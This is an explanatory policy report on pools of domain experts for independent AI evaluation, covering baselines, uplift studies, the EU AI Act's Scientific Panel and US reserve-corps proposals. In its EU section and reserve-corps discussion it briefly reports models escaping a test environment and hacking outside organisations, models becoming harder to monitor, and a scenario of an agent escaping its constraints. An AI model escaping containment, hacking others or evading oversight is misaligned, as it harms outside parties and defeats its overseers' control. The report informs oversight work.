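# Shared and publicly funded pools of domain experts for independent AI evaluation

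## What an expert pool is and what its members would do

In AI testing, an expert pool is a standing list of specialists, vetted in advance, whom one or more organizations can call on for particular tasks. The specialists are domain experts, meaning people from fields other than AI, such as virology, chemistry, medicine, law and cybersecurity, whose knowledge testers need to judge what a model can do in those fields. Many of the available experts are employed or otherwise paid by developers, the companies that build the models. A pool would give governments and other evaluators a supply of specialists who are not paid by developers.

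In an AI evaluation, a tester sets a model tasks, records what it does and compares the result with a standard, such as a threshold, an earlier model or human performance. Some tests can be marked automatically, for instance by running code the model wrote. Tests of dangerous or professional abilities need specialists at several stages, because a layperson cannot tell a sound laboratory plan from a fluent but mistaken one.

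### The tasks that need a specialist

The work begins with writing questions. A virologist knows which problems come up in the lab and which answers a quick web search would not supply. Writing these questions has become harder as models have improved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 21.1% for human experts and 52% for the Beam model on the text-only part of a virology test that experts wrote and reviewed. Beam's score only tied for third place among thirteen models. Question writers now have to find problems that specialists still solve better than models do, and that probably takes people nearer the top of their field.

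The figure of 21.1% is a human baseline, the score that qualified people get on the same test. Baselines matter because developers use them as thresholds. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its September 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats a result on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable once the model matches the experts' average of 22.1%, so the experts who took the test helped set that threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

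*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the labour involved. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio uses this benchmark to test AI agents on three computer-based tasks in molecular biology, some harmless and some open to misuse. To set a human baseline, the team recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming, and checked their CVs. Each person had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI, a rule the team enforced partly with screenshots from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The baseline used results from twelve people on one task, thirteen on another and nine on the third. The experts spent 175 hours in all, and their mean scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model beat the median expert on every task it did not refuse.

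Those 175 hours, which exclude task design, are little more than a month of full-time work for one person. That much time is easy enough to find, but each new project has to repeat the recruiting and checking, which here produced a rather weak standard for comparison. Liu and colleagues suspect that they did not get their biologists' best work, since several made coding errors on problems that a biologist would normally solve with a dedicated design tool. They also note that the field has no consensus on who counts as an "expert". A pool could use one definition across projects, but it would not have fixed the mismatch between the tasks and the way biologists work.

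Specialists also test whether models give dangerous help, an exercise the industry calls red teaming. The expert works with the model on a harmful scenario, often with the model's safeguards removed, and then rates the results. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 scored the model's usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the finding can depend on which chemists are chosen. The reviewers also caught order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic observed that users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry such errors forward.

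The person *using* the model in a test, however, may not need to be a specialist. In another exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders were independent domain experts, and the exercise gives no evidence that generalists could have done the grading.

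An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it. The most demanding kind takes place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models, over 39 four-hour sessions. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The result applies to models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. The study's design is less dated, and it required someone with bench experience to choose the tasks, define success for each and assess the work without knowing which group it came from.

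Studies done on paper need the most expert graders. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. Two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and more graders joined when scores were far apart. The group sizes imply some 700 plans and at least 2,800 gradings, or about 40 per expert. Amazon found material uplift only in the radiological domain and added safeguards there before wider release. Gupta and colleagues describe the reliance on human experts as a significant limitation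 in cost and scale, and suggest that AI systems could do a first round of grading for experts to check.

### What makes a list a pool

An expert pool combines four features. It is a standing list that exists before anyone needs it and outlasts any single project. Its members' credentials have been checked. Members have also been vetted in advance for ties to developers and, where the work involves secret material, for permission to see it. Finally, a procedure sets out who may call on the members, who picks the person for each job, and on what terms. This procedure is easy to overlook, but without it an evaluator with a directory of willing chemists would still have to negotiate every engagement from scratch.

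Permanent staff meet the first three conditions and need no call-up. Unlike occasional members, they build up shared methods over time. But an institute of modest size cannot employ a specialist in every branch of virology, chemistry and radiation physics, and may need some of them for only a few days a year. A one-off panel can bring in such specialists briefly, but it does not build up shared methods. Amazon found its 67 experts through much the same contacts it used to recruit the participants, and the next developer to run such a trial will have to search again.

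A commercial roster comes closest to a shared pool. Forum AI, a company that evaluates how models handle politically sensitive topics and breaking news, keeps a group of former policymakers, journalists and academics. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company argues that an evaluation's credibility depends largely on the choice of experts. It uses no anonymous raters, on the grounds that experts with public reputations to protect are harder to pressure or capture. This argument has some force for commentary on the news, but less for tests of whether models help with weapons, where specialists may have good reason to keep their names unpublished. The larger difference is that Forum AI decides who joins its roster and what work they do, whereas a shared pool would follow rules that no single company sets.

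### Who evaluates frontier models at the end of 2026

The main public evaluator in the United States is a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus more on the commercial potential of AI while continuing to evaluate safety (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By 12 October, Reuters was calling the unit CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White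 House*, 2026).

CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It relies largely on the rest of the government for specialist knowledge. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners in developing and conducting evaluations. CAISSI has little money to hire its own specialists. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose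 models, can call on a Scientific Panel of independent experts that the Act created.

Outside government, the evaluators are nonprofits and commercial vendors, and developers often choose which of them to work with. SecureBio recruits biologists project by project, as it did for ABC-Bench, with money from philanthropic funders and other collaborators. METR, another nonprofit, relies mainly on its own researchers to test how far models can act without supervision. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science, and ran the crop-disease exercise with another firm, Frontier Design Group. It turned to the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics for a test in biological sequence design. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology since 2018. All of these organizations have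 access to real expertise, but none keeps a list of experts that a rival evaluator or a government could draw on.

### The complaint of 2024 and what has changed

The pool proposals respond to concerns that too few people are equipped to evaluate AI and that auditors could lose their independence from the companies that hire them. Commenters raised both concerns when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI systems to account. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*, published in March 2024, summarises their replies. Anthropic wrote that red-teaming talent was inside private AI labs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that developers might avoid rigorous auditors in favour of more superficial ones. NTIA itself recognised only "possible deficiencies"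 in the supply, resources and independence of evaluators. It favoured more federal support for outside auditing and a government capacity to evaluate models directly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that companies typically "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

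Access has improved considerably since then. The US government had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow government tests before and after a model's release. Outside specialists now also take part in trials, including Amazon's, that are larger than any published by early 2024. There is less evidence of progress on independence. Amazon, which ran the largest trial described here, and Anthropic both chose their partners and published the results themselves. On the public side, CAISI had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. The shortage of 2024 has eased most for evaluators who work with developers, whereas a pool would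 supply independent ones.

Opinions differ on how to build an expert pool, and on whether to build one at all. European Union law provides for a standing panel of experts whom a public authority selects and can call upon. Some American proposals would create a reserve corps, whose members keep their ordinary jobs and enter government service for short periods. Under another design, developers pay through a levy or an agreed contribution, but a third party decides who evaluates which model, a rule known as neutral assignment. Sceptics would rather spend the money on permanent government staff or on contracts with organisations that already employ suitable experts. Much of the disagreement is about practical questions: which past or present ties to a developer should disqualify an expert, whether a government-run list can stay independent of the government, how long security vetting takes,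 and whether public money can compete with what developers pay.

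## A standing panel set up by law: the European Union's Scientific Panel

The European Union has already built the first of these designs. Its Scientific Panel has 60 members, who work for it part-time and keep their posts at universities, research institutes and nonprofits. The best argument for the arrangement is that it joins outside scientists to a regulator with legal powers. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model under threat of fines, whereas a nonprofit evaluator can test only what a developer agrees to show it. The panel can alert the office to a suspected danger without waiting for a request. Part-time terms also help with recruitment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sits on the panel and would be unlikely to take a full-time job at the Commission.

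### How the Commission built the panel

*Article 68* of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, creates the panel, lists its tasks and bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out more detailed rules, including a cap of 60 members, renewable two-year terms and voting procedures.

The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider, the Act's word for a developer (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The Commission named its 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). That was only two months before 2 August, when the AI Office could start demanding access to frontier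 models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Selection alone took more than eight months, and almost two years passed between the Act's adoption and the appointments. A private evaluator can recruit faster, but a regulator that began looking for experts only after an incident would face much the same delay. With a standing list, most of that delay occurs before an incident.

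The regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the places on the panel for nationals of EU states and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of those 30 countries gets one to three members, provided that it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the fields it needs. When candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers those of the under-represented gender.

The European Commission's page about the panel lists 49 members from the 30 countries. Every country except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and seven have the full three. The other 11 members are from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules allow 12 such outsiders on a panel of 60, so the Commission has room for only one more person from an American or British testing organisation. These quotas make sense for a body that 27 governments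 have to trust, though a panel chosen purely for skill in testing models would probably look different.

Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place go on a reserve list, which lasts for the panel's term. They update their declarations of interests before joining the list, as members do before appointment. The regulation specifies one use for the list, which is to replace members the Commission dismisses. It does not provide for national authorities or outside evaluators to call on these people directly.

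### How the panel works

For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It consults the panel's chair, then makes the choice itself based on expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. The tasks include developing evaluation methods and benchmarks and advising on which models pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. Members can also start work on their own initiative.

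The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 90 of the Act lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The main condition is "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

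To issue an alert, members draft a reasoned document that identifies the developer and sets out the facts. A simple majority of all members must then approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or close the matter, though it can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. If it acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer, with advice from a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel. The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

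Requiring 31 votes makes it hard to issue a warning about a specialised danger. Two biosecurity experts who saw a problem would have to persuade 29 colleagues, most of whom know little virology. The Commission justifies the threshold by the consequences an alert could have for a developer. This is fair, since an alert with majority support is also harder to dismiss as one member's preoccupation. The threshold may be somewhat easier to reach in practice, because the panel's own rules have to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

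The panel can also seek evidence from developers, but only through the Commission. The rapporteur of an existing task can make a request with the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without the material and that the request covers only what the task requires. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request and may refuse. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them. Most members could therefore vote on an alert without having seen the evidence, relying on three colleagues' account of it.

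Members can also test models themselves. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. If it appoints a panel member, the implementing regulation requires it to check whether the evaluation could compromise the member's other work for the panel and, if so, to pass that work to a colleague. The panel as a whole does not vote on these decisions.

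National regulators can also use the panel's experts. A market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the Act within one country) applies to the AI Office, explaining what help it needs and why. The AI Office weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries, and has two weeks to answer. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

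Article 69 of the Act allows the EU to charge member states for this help, at rates that the implementing regulation was meant to set. The regulation contains no rates, so the help is free for now. This suits small states that could never employ their own specialists, but it also removes one check on demand. If requests become numerous, the AI Office will have to ration the time of the panel's 60 part-time experts by judging which requests are "necessary and proportionate".

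### Many AI experts, few domain experts

The panel's weakness as a pool of domain experts goes back to how the Commission recruited it. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas and required candidates to show expertise in at least one:

- evaluation of models' capabilities, tendencies and impacts
- methods of risk assessment
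- technical safeguards
- misuse and risks from deployment
- offensive cyber capabilities
- developers' own security
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour or loss of control (a system acting outside its operators' control)
- measurement of the computing power used in training

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are only one item in the fourth area, alongside manipulation, discrimination and public health. Candidates also needed "proven scientific impact on AI/GPAI research or the study of AI impacts" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). A distinguished virologist who had never published on AI would not have met that requirement, even if she were very good at writing questions about viruses or grading the answers.

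Part of this narrowness comes from the Act, which asks for scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI. The implementing regulation is broader, allowing expertise in AI's impacts or expertise "otherwise relevant" to enforcement, and it mentions applied sectors. The call added the requirement for a research record on AI or its impacts, and the Commission could relax that requirement when it recruits for the next term, in 2028.

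The Commission says most of the panel's members work in academia but gives no breakdown by field. The best-known are mainly computer scientists. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of the 60 members come from its network. The Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge lists five current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced three members, who may overlap with the ELLIS group. Several others have tested frontier models professionally. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Michèle Finck, Céline Castets-Renard and Maarten Herbosch are legal scholars.

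The panel's clearest domain experts are Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, who trained as physicians and work on biosecurity. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in biomedicine in Vienna, is arguably a third. Chemists and nuclear specialists are harder to find. Nelson is Australian and Pannu Canadian, so each holds one of the 12 places open to people from outside the 30 countries. Two people are a small sample, but the nationality quota may be most restrictive in the fields where the panel has the fewest experts.

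Even two or three biosecurity experts could do a great deal by advising the AI Office on which baselines and reporting formats to accept in developers' evaluations of biological risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that these evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that they less consistently cover models offered outside standard release, for example through trusted-access programmes for selected users. Advising on baselines and formats takes only a handful of people with good judgment, so a rapporteur with two contributors could probably do it. The same three people could not grade a trial like Amazon's, which needed more experts than the panel has members.

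### The record since June 2026

The panel has existed for six months and has spent most of that time getting started. Meanwhile, in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

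On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes both the meeting and the requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming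 harder to monitor. The October meeting had covered monitoring, so this question may well have come from the panel.

This contribution is useful, since a developer can evade a badly drafted question without lying, but it is modest. The AI Office made the requests itself, and the panel did not have to gather 20 signatures for them. The special meeting took place more than two months after the Hugging Face hack.

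The chair introduced the panel to the member states in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026) reports that he and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, also met the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society advise on the Act. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November to discuss the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. The AI Office also invited members to suggest topics of their own.

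The Commission's report of that meeting mentions no opinion or qualified alert from the panel. The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions, with exceptions such as trade secrets, but does not expressly mention alerts, so the panel could in principle have issued one without the public knowing. That seems unlikely, since the panel is still working out the scope of its first projects.

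The absence of an alert does not count heavily against the panel. The AI Office already knew about the incidents, so it would have learned little from a formal warning. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes in summarising a *New York Times* investigation, and the Hugging Face hack began in such a test. If the exemption applies, an alert could not have given the AI Office powers that the Act withholds. A better test will be whether the panel issues an alert when it learns of a danger that the AI Office has missed or would prefer to ignore.

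### Does the panel advise more than it tests?

Critics can argue that the panel produces advice when regulators need more testing. The Commission itself calls the panel "an expert advisory body", and the tasks listed in Article 68 are giving advice, developing methods and supporting other authorities. The AI Office has few people to do the testing. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July, and the investigation that Uuk summarises found about 40 people in its AI safety unit in the autumn. The panel's 60 members are part-time advisers, so they add less testing capacity than 60 full-time testers would.

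The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired several outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The panel did not yet exist, which weakens this as evidence against it. The hiring does show that a contractor can provide a team with its own software and working routine, which an individual panel member cannot.

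In November, three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about evaluation results. They wrote this nearly six months after the panel's appointment, so they evidently did not think the panel had met this need.

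Article 92 already provides for testing. The Commission can appoint a panel member as an evaluator whenever the conditions for an evaluation are met, and that member would have legal powers of access that METR or SecureBio has never had when working for a developer. But the Commission has not reported any such appointment, and an appointed member would still need computing power, test software and several free weeks, which the panel seat does not provide.

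How much this matters depends on the kind of test. Testing whether a model can escape a sandbox or hide what it is doing mostly requires a few skilled engineers and good access. Some panel members do this work professionally, and the AI Office's staff could assist them. The panel could not grade a large uplift study in biology, but its members would be useful in designing the trial and judging whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

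Another European pool might offer a way to find more experts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators that enforce EU privacy law, opened its Support Pool of Experts to outside specialists in 2022. People apply through an open call, and the board hires individuals from the list for projects that help national authorities. Its AI work includes Isabel Barberá's 2025 guide to privacy risks in large language models and Kris Shrishak's 2025 reports on evaluating bias and on protecting people's data rights in AI systems. These are guidance documents that present their authors' views, not the board's. The pool has no collective power comparable to the qualified alert, but it lets a regulator hire one person for a specific task without assembling a panel or balancing nationalities.

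The AI Office could use its reserve list in a similar way. The people on it have met the call's criteria and declared their interests, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts from outside the panel. But those experts must meet the same basic conditions as panel members, including expertise in AI. The reserve list came from the same call as the panel, so it probably contains few virologists or chemists. To staff a large biological or chemical trial, the Commission would need to recruit domain experts separately, without requiring a research record on AI, perhaps as contractors working under an appointed evaluator.

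## A reserve of specialists called into government service

The main American design, the reserve corps, would bring specialists into government for days or weeks at a time, whereas members of the EU's panel advise a regulator from outside. The specialists would obtain security clearances in advance and become temporary federal employees when an agency needed them. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version, called a National AI Reserve Corps. Its authors work at three research groups: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI.

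### Why call people up instead of hiring them

One argument for a reserve is that the government would have to match private salaries to keep hundreds of AI security specialists on its permanent staff. O'Brien and colleagues think federal budgets could not cover the cost and that pay limits would probably prevent this anyway. Most of the relevant expertise is also outside government. Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while federal teams such as CAISI (now CAISSI) are small and overstretched. AI changes so fast that specialists who take permanent federal posts may soon fall behind, while reservists keep up through their regular jobs.

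A reserve also shortens the wait for specialists, because the government completes hiring and clearance before it needs them. Even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a high-level security clearance can take longer.

O'Brien and colleagues focus on emergencies and describe seven that could plausibly occur within two to five years. In one, an AI agent escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. The Hugging Face hack, eight months after they published, was a much smaller event, but it makes this scenario harder to dismiss.

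The argument about time also applies to ordinary testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If an agency starts looking for a radiochemist on the day a model arrives, the model will be public long before the chemist can start work.

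The argument about money is weaker for domain experts, because it rests on what AI companies pay AI researchers, and most virologists and chemists earn much less. A better reason to call them up is that an evaluator may need each of them for only a few days a year.

### How the National AI Reserve Corps would work

The corps would recruit from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations such as RAND run with government money. Independent researchers could also join. A programme office inside one agency would choose members by skill, sponsor their clearances, check their outside interests and handle requests from other agencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a "National AI Incident Coordinator" might lead it.

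Each member would be a special government employee (SGE), a status for people whom an agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year. SGEs face somewhat lighter ethics rules than regular staff and can keep drawing a private salary for the days they work for the government, even if the government also pays them. The corps would pay members on the ordinary federal scale while they served, unless Congress allowed more, and O'Brien and colleagues want employers to make up the difference as far as the law permits. Members would have job protections like those of military reservists.

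The corps would also train with agencies, perhaps twice a year, by working through a simulated crisis and then discussing what went wrong. Former officials told the team that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failure, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. A contractor's staff can be just as skilled, but an agency would find it harder to arrange joint drills with several contractors.

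O’Brien and colleagues leave open which part of government should run the corps. They compare four candidates.

| Possible host | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| White House | It has housed technical recruits before, in the U.S. Digital Service, and its prestige would attract applicants | It has little operational machinery, and a new administration could drop the programme |
| Department of Energy | It has one of the government's largest concentrations of scientists and long experience of working with universities and industry | Responding to emergencies is not its main job |
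| Department of Homeland Security | It has legal powers over emergency preparedness and cybersecurity, and already runs a Surge Capacity Force | Its resources are committed elsewhere, and several researchers at AI companies said they would be less likely to join |
| NIST | The staff of its AI testing unit understand the risks and know what kind of talent a crisis would require | The unit has few resources, a heavy workload and little experience of crises |

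Homeland Security has the best legal basis for crisis response. The Department of Energy looks stronger for routine evaluation, since its scientists could help select and supervise outside specialists and its lack of an emergency role would hardly matter. NIST is the obvious alternative because its testing unit already leads the unclassified evaluations, but it could not run a corps on that unit's present budget. As a partial remedy, O’Brien and colleagues suggest that agencies that borrow reservists reimburse the host agency.

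The executive branch could start a corps without a new hiring law. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, could create a special appointment category for it. O'Brien and colleagues prefer legislation, because only Congress can relax the pay rules and provide dedicated money.

### The hiring routes that already exist

An agency has to appoint a person by some other route before SGE status can apply. O'Brien and colleagues examine three such routes, along with contracts, and judge each by whether it could bring AI specialists into government during a crisis. The results look rather different for an evaluator that wants independent biologists.

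The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits. The lender can keep paying some or all of the salary, so a borrowed expert may cost the government nothing. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended once for up to two more. They can also be intermittent, so an agency could sign the agreement early and call on the person later. But a first agreement usually takes three to six months to arrange, and the lender can end it at any time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a university would withdraw its people in a crisis, when it would most want them itself.

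They regard the exclusion of for-profit companies as the Act's biggest limitation and propose that Congress amend the law. For independent evaluation, the exclusion is an advantage because it keeps out anyone on a developer's payroll while still allowing experts from universities, where many virologists and chemists work. It does not exclude a professor who consults for a developer, so the agency would still have to ask about outside income.

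Agencies can also appoint individual experts and consultants from anywhere, including companies. These people may waive their federal pay and keep their outside salary, and those who work only intermittently can stay on indefinitely. The main restriction is that they may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in for missing staff. This could prevent NIST from appointing an outside engineer to run the same tests as its own engineers. Appointing a plant pathologist would be less of a problem if nobody on the staff did that work. But agencies have made few unpaid appointments. The Federal Trade Commission had nine such experts in the 2021 fiscal year and two in the years just before.

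Schedule A is a group of appointment categories that OPM exempts from the usual competitive examination. One covers a "critical hiring need", and O'Brien and colleagues think an agency might fill such a post within days or a couple of weeks. The appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended once for another 30. Another category lets university faculty fill scientific posts for up to 130 working days a year. O'Brien and colleagues don't emphasize it because it excludes experts from industry. It may still be the best fit for domain experts, since its 130-day cap matches the SGE limit and it requires no agreement with the university. However, the government has to pay the full cost because Schedule A has no provision for sharing or waiving salaries.

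The last option is a standby contract, under which experts obtain clearances in advance and bill only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters occur. Such contracts take months to set up, and an agency needs enough expertise of its own to supervise the contractor. Contractors' staff are generally not bound by federal employees' conflict-of-interest rules. That makes recruitment easier, but an evaluator would have to write its own independence requirements into the contract.

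An agency could assemble a small list of academic specialists under existing law. It would need someone to recruit them and handle the paperwork, but O'Brien and colleagues report that federal hiring teams are often understaffed and unfamiliar with AI. Without a central office, several agencies might also pursue the same few people.

### The Tech Force Reserve

A second proposal comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) recommends a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" alongside the US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists for fixed terms. Reservists would be SGEs who kept their private-sector jobs, as in the National AI Reserve Corps. The Pentagon would run a pilot, and Congress could authorise $100 million for pay and security clearances. Mahmood says the defence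 secretary could begin a smaller pilot under existing powers.

A hundred million dollars would pay for more than 1,100 reservists serving the maximum 130 days, or several thousand serving a week or two, before training and administration. This estimate assumes pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale, which O'Brien and colleagues put at about $163,000 a year in 2025, before local supplements. At that rate, 130 days' work costs roughly $80,000, and a Top Secret clearance adds at least $5,000. A hundred million dollars is also ten times the annual budget of NIST's testing unit.

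O'Brien and colleagues want help in a crisis, while Mahmood wants technologists who can help the Pentagon adopt AI. To support testing, Mahmood separately asks Congress to increase funding for NIST's testing unit and establish it in law. Neither proposal would create a list of biologists or chemists for evaluators to use.

### The president's strategic reserve

In NSPM-11, a national security memorandum dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum gives the job of creating it to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Leah Siskind's July opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, almost certainly discusses this reserve.

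The memorandum left most practical questions open. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that the reserve would draw on private-sector talent as needed, but that the memorandum does not explain how OPM should create it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve has no appropriation and no lasting basis in statute, so it might not survive a change of president. It is unclear whether OPM has recruited anyone since June.

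Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a similar body, the Cleared AI Talent Reserve, through the annual defence bill. Members would come from industry, universities or both, and would complete their security clearances before joining. The House drafts that the group reviewed in June contained more modest measures, including a pilot to bring the Tech Force into the Pentagon and another to speed up recruitment in critical technologies. A reserve created by statute would be more durable than one based on a memorandum, and the group is right to insist on funding. However, its proposed reserve is still intended for crises and for AI experts.

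NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security uses. Specialists from the reserve could plausibly help with that work, but the White House and Crowell & Moring describe the reserve and the testing methods separately.

### What earlier schemes achieved

Congress considered two civilian reserves in 2021. A House bill would have created a National Digital Reserve Corps of technologists who would work for federal agencies 30 days a year, and a Senate bill would have piloted a civilian cybersecurity reserve. Neither became law in that Congress, which is evidence that a reserve is hard to enact but little evidence about whether one would work.

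SGE status has been in use for longer. Agencies use it mainly for members of advisory boards, but O'Brien and colleagues cite a federal audit that found an average of about 2,000 SGEs a year working outside such boards between 2005 and 2014. The government evidently knows how to employ part-time experts in large numbers, though it has less experience keeping them on call for a shared purpose.

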